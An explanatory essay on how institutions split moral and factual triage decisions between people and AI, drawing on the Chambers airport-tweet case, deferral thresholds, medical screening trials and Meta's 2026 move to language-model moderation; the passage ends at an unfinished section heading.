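# Dividing moral decisions between people and AI triage systems

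## Value judgements, triage and the question of who decides

Triage means sorting cases by urgency, risk or difficulty to decide which get human attention and in what order. Hospital staff triage patients, but many other institutions face more cases than their people can judge: social media companies with reported posts, police forces with calls, child protection agencies with allegations of neglect, visa offices with applications. Many now leave part of the sorting to software. Some programs only put the cases in order, while others close some of them before any person has looked. Many of these cases depend on moral judgement as well as fact, so someone has to settle which decisions people should keep. How the sorting affects those decisions also matters, because a person who judges a case after a machine has sorted it sees only what the machine passed on.

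### A tweet about an airport

On 6 January 2010 Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old finance supervisor, learned that bad weather had closed Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster, in the north of England. He was due to fly from there nine days later to visit a woman he had met on Twitter. He told his roughly 600 followers that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!"

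The story comes from *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the High Court judgment that ended the case. Several people sorted the message in turn, with no machine involved, and the judges set out what each of them did with it.

Nobody reacted for five days. Then an off-duty airport security manager, searching at home for mentions of the airport, found the tweet. He passed it to his own manager, whose job was to grade threats. "Credible" threats went straight to the Ministry of Defence and "non-credible" ones to the airport police. The second manager graded the tweet non-credible, partly because it carried the sender's name and the sender was due to fly soon. Neither grade allowed him to drop the matter, so he sent it to the airport police. They took no action themselves but told South Yorkshire Police, who arrested Chambers at work. An investigating officer noted that there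 was no evidence of anything more than a foolish joke. The police asked the Crown Prosecution Service for advice, and Chambers was still charged. Magistrates convicted him of sending a message "of a menacing character", the Crown Court upheld the conviction in March 2011, and the High Court quashed it in July 2012.

Some of the questions in this case are factual, such as whether Chambers meant what he wrote, whether anyone who read the tweet was frightened, and how often similarly worded messages come before an attack. Better evidence would help answer these questions, but it would not settle how small a chance of a real bomb justifies arresting a man over a joke, or how many jokers the police should question to catch one bomber. Two people could agree on every fact, including the probability of a bomb, and still disagree about the arrest because one cares more about free speech and the other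 more about the passengers.

The security manager who found the tweet testified that he did not know whether it was a joke, but that even a joke could cause major disruption, so it had to be investigated. He left the factual question open and acted on a view about acceptable risk. The High Court took a different view, holding that the offence was not aimed at inconvenience.

### The terms

A *value-laden decision* depends both on the facts and on how much weight to give competing goods, harms or rights. Whether to arrest Chambers was such a decision, unlike the factual question of whether he had a ticket to Belfast.

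Suppose Twitter had run a program over his message. The program might have produced a *risk score*, a number for how likely some outcome is, such as 0.30 for the chance that the message was a real threat. A *threshold* is the score at which the institution treats a case differently. If the company sends everything above 0.25 to a reviewer and removes everything above 0.90, the tweet goes to a reviewer. This is a *deferral*, in which the program passes the case to a person instead of deciding it. An *override* occurs when a person departs from the program's recommendation, for example by leaving the tweet up when the program proposes removal.

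A *false positive* is acting on a case that did not call for action, such as the arrest of Chambers. A *false negative* is failing to act on a case that did, such as ignoring a tweet whose author then plants a bomb. With any given program, a lower threshold means fewer false negatives and more false positives, and someone has to decide how bad each error is before anyone can calculate the best threshold. The two errors also harm different people. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) covers four posts that Meta wrongly removed and then restored, among them a Ukrainian's warning to politicians that they would be "judged and beaten harshly" by their actions. In that decision, the Board repeated an earlier request that Meta measure its false negatives for threats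 against human rights defenders and its false positives for political speech.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. For example, a reviewer might remove a tweet because it is labelled "likely threat", without looking at the conversation around it.

*Discretion* is the freedom of an official or reviewer to weigh the particulars of a case within the rules. The manager who graded the tweet had very little, since he could choose the label but had to report the tweet to somebody either way. Meta's ordinary reviewers seem to be in a similar position, judging by the Oversight Board's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister*. In a reply on Threads in January 2024, a user called for an official explanation of a party funding scandal and added hashtags telling the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, to "drop dead", a phrase that Japanese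 speakers mostly use as an insult. Two reviewers in turn found that the reply broke the rules on violence, although both spoke Japanese and knew the country's politics. The Oversight Board explained that Meta's front-line reviewers follow fixed criteria and have no power to assess whether a threat is credible. A threatening phrase plus a target is enough for removal.

### Three ways to divide the work

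In *partial automation*, the machine decides the clear cases and defers the rest to people. *Ranking* leaves every decision to people, who work through the cases in the order the machine sets. In *recommendation*, the machine proposes an answer for each case and a person signs it. Real systems often mix the three, which differ considerably in what a person can change.

Partial automation is about volume. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, sets the aim of automating part of a large mass of decisions apart from the more common aim of helping a person with single ones. Computer scientists have worked out the hand-over in some detail under the name "learning to defer". In *Predict Responsibly* (2017) the model either predicts or says PASS. If *M* is the model's answer, *D* the human decision-maker's, and *s* is 1 for PASS and 0 otherwise,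 the system's answer is

(1 − *s*) · *M* + *s* · *D*

Rejection learning, an older method, considers only the model's performance when deciding which cases to pass to a person. Learning to defer counts the errors of the model and the person together, so the model should learn to pass along the cases where the person is likely to do better, which may not be the ones where the model is least accurate. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) adds that the expert may have information the model lacks, for example because of privacy rules, and the model must decide when to defer without having that information.

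The human reviewer has full control over cases the machine defers but can't change the ones it closes unless somebody appeals. Whoever sets the thresholds has considerable control over both. In value-laden decisions, the facts may not supply a right answer to count errors against, and the nearest substitute is usually what earlier reviewers decided. If those reviewers applied a crude rule, the model learns it. In the Japanese case, the Oversight Board warned Meta that when moderators remove figurative statements under a rigid rule, automation is likely to reproduce and amplify the mistake.

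A system that only ranks cases leaves people all their power over the cases they reach, but it can also determine which cases they don't reach. If staff can read 200 reports a day and 1,000 come in, ranking a report 201st or lower amounts to deciding to do nothing about it, at least that day. No reviewer can override that decision because no reviewer knows about it. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) illustrates what can happen to a report that nobody reaches. A Facebook user reported a post three times in February 2023. Meta's system automatically closes a report if no one has reviewed it within 48 hours, and it did so here. The post stayed up for nearly two years without a human moderator looking at it, and Meta did not find that it broke the rules until the user had appealed and the Board had picked the case. Meta's cut-off was based on time rather than rank,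 but a cut-off based on rank would have had the same effect on the person who complained.

Recommendation gives people the most power on paper, since a person signs off on every case and can change any of them. How much of that power people use is an empirical question, and not all the evidence suggests that they simply defer to the AI. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Yet they also made less effort when the AI was confident. In the paper's analysis, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from automating selectively. This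 supports partial automation over recommendation, though the experiment used a task with right answers.

Experts seem to do better than this. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 human experts played a question-answering game alongside 16 AI agents, and the teams beat both the humans and the AI agents playing alone. The experts failed to use a correct AI suggestion in only 3.9% of opportunities and followed a misleading one in only 1.7%. But when an expert and the AI gave different answers, the model's reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide to whether to trust it. Somebody who has to sign a recommendation most needs a reliable confidence figure in such cases, when they are inclined to override the AI.

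The person can also judge first and have the machine check afterwards. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites work by Dai and Singh on when each order suits a hospital. They found that an AI that screens first reduces unnecessary treatment for low-risk patients, while an AI that gives a second opinion after the specialist makes missed diagnoses less likely for high-risk patients. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was better to leave the AI out.

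### Schneier's proposal

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes decisions based on fact from decisions based on judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so he argues that a patient should want a machine to answer it if the machine is more accurate than a doctor. He thinks people should keep the decisions that have no factual answer, such as what the right immigration policy is or how to weigh one neighbour's right to play music against another's right to quiet. He tentatively suggests that people could work out the rules and machines could apply them, then "kick the hard cases back to us". This would be partial automation in which people control the thresholds and decide the deferred cases.

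Schneier uses chess to support the factual half of his argument. For most of history the best player was a human. In the 1990s a computer, Deep Blue, beat the best human, and for some time afterwards a good human with a good computer could beat either alone. Now the best computer wins on its own. He expects many factual tasks to follow the same course, including a period when a human and a computer do best together.

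Experiments bear out part of this. Afroogh and colleagues report a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others that covered 106 studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 on a scale of standard deviations, and by 0.27 on decision tasks. The average hides a split, however:

| Who did better alone | Effect of combining them, against the better one alone |
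|---|---|
| The humans | gain of 0.46 |
| The AI | loss of 0.54 |

Where the machine is ahead, adding a person tends to make the result worse, so Schneier's patient is right to want the machine alone. The middle period, when people and machines do best together, looks less dependable than the chess story suggests, because the gains came where people were still stronger. None of this applies to immigration policy, which has no score by which to judge who did better.

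The proposal depends first on whether questions of fact can be separated from questions of value as neatly as the examples of the tumour and the noisy neighbour suggest. Some of Schneier's readers doubted this in the comments. The Chambers case is awkward for him because the courts mixed the two. The Crown Court treated "menacing" as an objective question of fact, but one to be answered by "applying the standards of an open and just society". The High Court also assessed the tweet objectively. It relied on evidence that no reader had been alarmed, but it also asked how a reasonable member of the public "of normal fortitude" would have reacted. How much fortitude a society may expect of its members can hardly be measured. A program that scored tweets for menace would have to take that standard from somebody, yet its output would still look like an estimate of fact.

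The other doubt is whether people really decide the cases that reach them. For Schneier's scheme to work, somebody or something has to recognise that a case is hard, and the person who receives it has to be free to judge it. Either step can fail. In one Oversight Board case, users had reported a post from a Croatian online platform 397 times. Meta encourages its reviewers to escalate a post when in doubt, to staff who may assess intent, but no reviewer escalated this one. In the Japanese case, the Oversight Board considered leaving such death threats to Meta's specialists alone. It decided against this because there are far fewer specialists than ordinary reviewers, so more real threats would have stayed online.

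Passing a case on can also change how it looks to the next person. The Crown Court counted it against Chambers that airport staff had been concerned enough to report his tweet. The High Court pointed out that the staff had in fact graded the tweet as no credible threat and reported it because their duties required them to. A reviewer who opens a case that a machine has flagged could easily make the same mistake by treating the flag itself as evidence.

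## Medical scans: how triage works when there is a right answer

High blood sugar can damage the vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It is a leading cause of blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early. They look for it in photographs of the retina, which they grade from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most severe form). Patients with a grade of 3 or above need to see a specialist. Two doctors may grade the same photograph differently, but the disease has an actual severity, so at least one of them is wrong. Medical scans are therefore a good test of triage, because we can count its errors against right answers.

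### Two tasks in reading an eye photograph

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues that automating this kind of work involves both predicting the diagnosis and choosing which photographs the machine should handle. Earlier research had tended to treat these two tasks as one. An algorithm that beats doctors on average may still do worse than they do on some images, and the average doesn't show which ones.

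The researchers trained a neural network on a large collection of photographs, most of them graded by one to three doctors. They tested it on a much smaller set. Many doctors had graded each of these photographs separately, and several had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which the researchers treated as the right answer. They reduced the question to whether the patient should go to a specialist.

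For the second task they trained two more small networks, one to predict where doctors were likely to go wrong and one to predict where the algorithm was. They sorted the images by the difference, gave the algorithm those where its advantage looked greatest, and shared the doctors' gradings among the rest. If *S* is the set of images the machine handles alone, *T* is the remainder, *g*(*x*) is the machine's error on image *x* and *f*(*x*, *k*) is the error after *k* units of human effort, the aim is to minimise

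sum of *g*(*x*) over *S* + sum of *f*(*x*, *k*) over *T*

without spending more human effort than is available. The learning-to-defer formula in the previous section sends each case to the machine or to one person. Here *k* can vary, so the effort saved on one image can go to another.

The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, the algorithm's was 4%, and dividing the images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving doctors the roughly 5% of images on which they were less likely to err than the algorithm. The rest came from using the freed effort to have several doctors grade each difficult image and vote. When the researchers sorted the images by true error rates instead of predicted ones, the results were much better still. They concluded that work on predicting errors might be more useful than further small improvements in diagnosis.

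Raghu and colleagues also looked for images that the algorithm could safely handle alone. When they sorted the images by the algorithm's own uncertainty, it made no errors on the first 35%. Sorting with the two error-predicting networks raised this to 44%. They conclude that even someone who considers a machine's mistake far worse than a doctor's could hand over a large share of the work. This is a little optimistic, since they located the first error by checking against the right answers, and a clinic would have to decide where to stop without those answers. On a second set of photographs with noisier grades, the first tenth of the images contained two mistakes in one of three runs of the error predictor.

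Some choices in the experiment were not about diagnosing eye disease. The researchers set the algorithm's threshold so that it referred as many patients as the doctors did, which kept the cost of follow-up at its existing level. In calculating the error rate, they also treated a missed case of disease and a needless referral as equally bad. Both choices are sensible for an experiment, but a patient might disagree with the second.

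### A rule for handing cases over

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved what the best way of dividing cases looks like for any given model. Take the loss to expect if the machine decides the case, subtract the loss to expect if a person does, and send the case to the person if

machine's expected loss − person's expected loss > *t*

The loss is whatever measure of badness the designer chooses. If there are enough people to take every case they would handle better, *t* is zero. If people can take only a limited share of cases, *t* rises until no more than that share exceeds it. The person's expected loss must also reflect how much experts disagree about the particular case. Using the experts' average answer instead gives a biased result.

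The rule is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a missed harm costs 5 and a wrong action costs 1, in whatever units the institution uses. Sending a case to a person costs 0.3, which covers the reviewer's time and also the reviewer's own errors. The machine estimates the probability of harm, *p*. The expected costs are then:

- 5*p* if the machine clears the case
- 1 − *p* if the machine acts on it
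- 0.3 if a person reviews it

Review has a lower expected loss than clearing when *p* is above 0.06, since 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, and a lower expected loss than acting when *p* is below 0.70. People should therefore review the cases between 0.06 and 0.70, while the machine clears those below 0.06 and acts on those above 0.70.

Now swap the two error costs, so that a missed harm costs 1 and a wrong action costs 5. Clearing costs *p* and acting costs 5(1 − *p*), and the band for human review runs from 0.30 to 0.94. In general, if a missed harm costs *m*, a wrong action *w* and a review *r*, people should see the cases between *r*/*m* and 1 − *r*/*w*. Both bands in the example are 0.64 wide, but real cases seldom spread themselves evenly over the scale. Imagine 1,000 cases, of which 800 score 0.02, 150 score 0.15, 30 score 0.50 and 20 score 0.80:

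| | Missed harm 5, wrong action 1 | Missed harm 1, wrong action 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Band for human review | 0.06 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.94 |
| Cases a person judges | 180 | 50 |
| Cases the machine clears | 800 | 950 |
| Cases the machine acts on | 20 | 0 |
| Harms to expect among cleared cases | 16 | 38.5 |

Both columns use the same model and the same cases. Somebody whose case scores 0.15 gets a human hearing in one office but not in the other, purely because the offices disagree about which mistake is worse. Somebody whose case scores 0.80 gets a hearing only in the other office.

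Suppose a staff shortage limits the office in the first column to 150 reviews. For a case at 0.15, the machine's best option is to clear it, with an expected loss of 0.75, and a review reduces that by 0.45. For a case at 0.50, the best option is to act, with an expected loss of 0.50, and a review reduces that by only 0.20. All 150 reviews therefore go to cases at 0.15, and the machine acts alone on the cases where harm is as likely as not. A common shortcut is to send people the cases the machine is least certain about. Raghu and colleagues tried this with the formula *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.50, and it improved on using the doctors or the algorithm alone. But the formula gives the two errors equal weight. With the first column's figures, it would give priority to the cases at 0.50, even though reviewing those at 0.15 would prevent more loss.

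The example also assumes that the model stays the same when the thresholds move, which may not be true. Okati and colleagues showed that a model trained to decide every case is often not the best one to use with triage. A model can do better if it is trained to be accurate on the cases it will keep, at the expense of accuracy on those it will pass to people. In a small artificial test, their ordinary model had an average loss of 0.0053 when it worked alone and 0.0020 when the best triage rule for that model sent some cases to people. A model trained for triage reached 0.0009, but its loss rose to 0.0031 when they combined it with the triage rule meant for the ordinary model. An institution that trains a model around one band and later changes its mind about the costs may therefore have to retrain it.

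The same researchers tested their method on 10,000 pictures of galaxies and 24,783 tweets containing words associated with hate speech, and it beat four other methods at most levels of human involvement. For the tweets, the right answer was whichever label most of three to five paid labellers had chosen, so a labeller in the minority was wrong by definition. Deciding the right answer by majority vote may be tolerable for galaxies, but it is less convincing for hate speech and would be even less convincing for moral priorities, such as who should receive a donor organ.

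### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People reasonably demand far more confidence in the safety of the drug. In the worked example, clearing a case means accepting the hypothesis that it is harmless, and the lower limits of 0.06 and 0.30 reflect two different judgments about how much doubt is tolerable.

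Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. This would suit AI triage well, because the model could supply *p* and the institution could decide how bad each kind of error would be. It resembles Schneier's division between questions of fact and questions of judgement. Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one, so scientists still have to decide how much evidence they need to accept it.

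Machine learning gives Rudner's answer some practical weight. The network that graded eye photographs produced numbers between 0 and 1, but networks of this kind are often badly calibrated, so Raghu and colleagues had to devise a way to convert the numbers into probabilities. Circumstances can also change after a model is built. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) concludes that letting a machine act only on the cases where it is confident helps consistently only if its more confident answers are right more often. Confidence based on the amount of past data worked well where the main problem was missing data. When Doku tested it on film ratings from a later period than the training data, it failed to meet that condition as often as random selection did. Measures that took recent changes into account did better but did not fully solve the problem.

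Errors in *p* matter most near a threshold. If the machine reports 0.05 for a group of cases whose true rate of harm is 0.12, it will clear them at an expected cost of 0.60 each, twice the cost of a review. How thoroughly to test the model before relying on 0.05 again depends on how bad the missed harms would be. Still, Jeffrey's division has a practical advantage that Rudner's reply doesn't remove. If the institution writes the costs down separately from the model, people can see and argue about them, which they can't do if an engineer picks a threshold of 0.06 because it seems about right.

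### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), but these specialists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025), which covers the cancers found at screening, lists four trial sites in south-west Sweden, including Malmö and Lund. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists.

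The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in the image. It never closed a case by itself, so in the formula above *S* was empty and the score only determined whether *k* was 1 or 2. The trial therefore supports moving radiologists' attention from some scans to others, but it does not test leaving low-risk scans to the software alone.

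Reading workload fell by 44.2%, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI support affects doctors' diagnoses. The other main results were:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

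Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and the researchers chose their rate as the trial's main outcome. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be lower or somewhat higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the result met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is accurate as a count (82 against 93) but claims more than the trial established.

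The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support, but some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed the woman, a problem called overdiagnosis. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening caught, so finding such harmless cancers also raises it. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. However, Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These figures are descriptive, but they are consistent with screening having caught dangerous cancers earlier.

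Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, did not fall. Someone who mainly fears a missed cancer and someone who mainly fears a needless recall could therefore both prefer the new system. Triage can sometimes avoid a conflict of values by reducing one error without increasing the other, though the question of overdiagnosis remains open.

Someone still has to set the cut-off between 9 and 10, and its meaning can change with the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version that MASAI used with a later one on old mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that updates the software but leaves the cut-off at 10 changes which women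 get a second reader, possibly without anyone deciding to. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

### Dividing the cases or giving advice

In MASAI, the software assigned each scan to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial compared the whole package with standard practice, so it can't show how much each part contributed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This takes more of the radiologists' time than MASAI's method, but the AI doesn't influence their first judgement.

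The distinction matters because advice has a mixed record. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That result is now best read as describing earlier systems, most of which gave advice to a person who then decided. Dividing the cases avoids one way this arrangement can fail, since nobody has to work out when to overrule a machine that is usually right.

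More recent results are still mixed, but they show more clearly where advice helps. Sánchez finds the strongest evidence in tasks where software points out something for the doctor to check. In a trial with 685 patients, software that highlighted possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors gained much less from advice on open-ended diagnosis. In the one randomised trial that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors made little use of its better diagnoses.

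Other studies in the review found the opposite problem. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and even doctors trained in how AI works followed mistaken advice. In one study, the detection rate in doctors' unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics adopted AI. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and Sánchez treats it as a warning sign that needs further research. If the effect is real, it would also matter when people and AI divide the work, because the people who receive the hard cases need skills that may have weakened through using AI.

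For some tasks, the machine may be able to work alone. Sánchez also describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a program looked for retinopathy without any specialist checking its answers. It correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator. Those targets set how many missed cases were acceptable, so people had answered Rudner's question before the trial began.

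*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) directly tested dividing decisions between people and an algorithm. In the experiment, 800 people recruited online assigned 20 imaginary patients to 10 appointment slots, aiming for as many as possible to turn up. The system made the assignments it was most confident about and left the rest to the participant, who did not see the system's choices. A learning procedure determined how many to leave. The combination did better than either the participants or the algorithm alone. The design favoured this result, because the researchers gave participants more accurate information about the patients than the algorithm had. That advantage is realistic for a clerk who knows the patients, but not for a reviewer who works from the same file as the machine.

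### What a one-sided pile does to the reader

Dividing the cases has its own weakness, because people's error rate may depend on which cases the machine sends them. The worked example assumed a constant error rate when it fixed the cost of review, which includes the reviewer's errors, at 0.3. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in two steps in *Too Much of the Same*.

They first looked at which cases three deferral methods pass on to a person. In a collection of chest X-rays, only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer about a tenth of all scans, each method passed on between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. This is partly desirable, since the machine was trained on few examples and a person should look. But it also changes the mix of scans the reviewer sees. If the test scans had the same mix as the training scans, about one in seven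 deferred scans would show a collapsed lung, compared with about one in thirty overall. The effect was more extreme in a collection of tweets, where a category the researchers had made scarce in the training data made up about nine tenths of the deferred tweets.

In the second step, the researchers recruited 300 people online for an experiment and kept 226 after removing those who had repeatedly left the browser tab. Each participant sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. The researchers did not tell participants whether their answers were right.

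People did worse on whichever type they saw most. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when the mix was even, 62% when nearly all were smooth, and 79% when few were. People probably expect a more even mix, so after answering "smooth" many times in a row they begin to doubt themselves and switch, often wrongly. In both one-sided groups, switches that followed longer runs of identical answers were more likely to be mistakes. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

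The harm to overall accuracy is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% or 66% in the others, but in the statistical model the mix had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.735), and had a strong effect only in combination with the type of galaxy. When one type was more common, people seem to have made fewer errors on the rare type and more on the common one, which lowered their overall accuracy because they saw so many of the common type. The participants were lay people looking at galaxies, and radiologists may respond differently.

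Earlier research found nearly the reverse. People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour in a mammogram, tend to miss it more often because it is rare. Pesenti and colleagues call this the prevalence effect and say it has appeared in real breast screening as well as in laboratories. For a radiologist with a pile of low-risk scans, the prevalence effect would mean more missed cancers, whereas the galaxy result would mean more false alarms. MASAI's overall figures show no sign that either problem outweighed the benefits, but the trial's main results don't separate the piles.

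The direction matters because one error may be much worse than the other. If reviewers miss rare harms because most of their cases are of one kind, and a missed harm is five times as bad as a wrong action, the loss from review could rise well above 0.3 while the reviewers' overall accuracy hardly changed. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind, or accounting for the change in human accuracy in the deferral method. The second option makes the thresholds harder to calculate, because they depend on how well people judge the cases they receive, which itself depends partly on the thresholds.

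## Posts on Facebook and Instagram

Whether a cartoon of policemen beating a man should stay online is partly a question of values. This makes posts harder to grade than eye photographs, which doctors can discuss until they agree. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies its rules to billions of posts. It has long used software for part of this work, and in 2026 it began handing much of the rest to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

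### The route of a post

Software can stop a post before anyone else sees it. Meta keeps collections of images and videos that its reviewers have already judged, called Media Matching Service banks. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how they work. Meta converts each banked image into a string of data, or hash, and the software looks for posts that match it. Each bank belongs to a particular policy, such as Meta's policy on dangerous organisations. Meta can set a bank to delete a match, cover it with a warning screen or leave it alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts.

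A bank can only recognise material that somebody has judged before. For other posts, Meta relies on programs that flag likely violations and on user reports. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, one program picks out posts that may harm people, especially those likely to spread widely, and ranks them for human review. Neither a flag nor a report guarantees that a person will look at the post.

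Posts that reach people usually go to ordinary reviewers, who can pass difficult cases to Meta's specialists. Users can appeal the result, but the appeal may not reach a person either. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures OSB 1* (2024) describes a user who reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman as pornography. Meta's system closed the report automatically because no one had reviewed it within 48 hours, then automatically closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the user appealed to the Oversight Board and the Board selected the case.

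The Board is the last stage, and it can't hear every appeal. According to its list of *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out its decisions on individual posts. Meta must also answer the Board's recommendations about the system as a whole, but it can refuse to follow them. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025.

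Meta therefore controls almost everything that determines who judges a post. Its staff write the policies and train and test the models, so the company decides how confident a program must be before it removes something. Its budget determines how many reviewers there are, and so how many cases people can take. Cutting the number of reviewers has much the same effect as raising *t* in the deferral rule for medical scans, because cases that would have gone to a person stay with the machine. The Board can reverse the outcome for a particular post but does not set the policies, the thresholds or the number of reviewers.

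### The plan of March 2026

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules, wherever the new systems consistently did better than its existing methods. The rules would stay the same. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the new tools are based on large language models and that Meta would rely less on outside companies, such as Accenture, that supply reviewers.

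Meta reserved a few decisions for people. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives Meta's staff "the final decision" on appeals against disabled accounts, and they also inform law enforcement when the law requires it. The announcement has weaker wording, in which people "play a key role" in such decisions. That could describe someone who only signs off on a model's proposals, so the first version is the more useful promise.

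Both versions sensibly cover decisions that can seriously affect somebody's life, but neither specifically requires a person to decide whether to remove a post or leave it up. The promise about accounts applies to the appeal, so a model could disable an account and no person would have to review it unless the owner objected.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. That half excludes posts that older software handled alone. Meta intended the models to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. If their share of a type of content rose from 50% to 90%, people would judge 10 of every 100 cases instead of 50.

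Accounts of the Financial Times report disagree about when AI tools began handling half of Meta's moderation tasks. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, whereas Social Media Today (2026) says that the tools manage half of the tasks "now". The later date is much more likely, because Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had been testing the systems the previous year and was only beginning to deploy them.

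The Financial Times also reported that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites the quality of the new systems.

### Reasons to automate

Some of Meta's examples are persuasive. In early tests, one system found 5,000 scams a day that tried to trick people into giving up their login details and that no review team had caught. Another detected that somebody had logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer might think each change harmless, but together they suggested that the account had been stolen. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

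Speed matters too, because a threat or an intimate image can do most of its damage before a human reviewer sees it. When thousands of reviewers apply the same rule, two users who post the same joke may get different decisions. A single model should reduce this unfairness, but it will also repeat its mistakes more consistently, so the benefit depends on how good the rule is and how well the model applies it.

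The harm to reviewers is a reason to automate even if the machine is no more accurate than they are. Moderators spend their days looking at some of the worst material on the internet. Former moderators have sued Facebook, claiming that the job gave them post-traumatic stress disorder. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta outsourced some of this work to teams in Kenya, and that critics have called its partner there, Sama, a "sweatshop" because of how it treated its poorly paid staff. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the jobs better suited to machines. Someone could reasonably accept a few more mistakes to spare people this work.

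The most distressing posts can be hard to judge. Footage of a killing, for example, may be propaganda for the killers or evidence against them. Matching software can remove later copies of a video without anyone watching them, but somebody may still have to watch the first. A smaller group of reviewers could also see a higher proportion of difficult and disturbing cases, so their pay, working hours and medical support would still matter.

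### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

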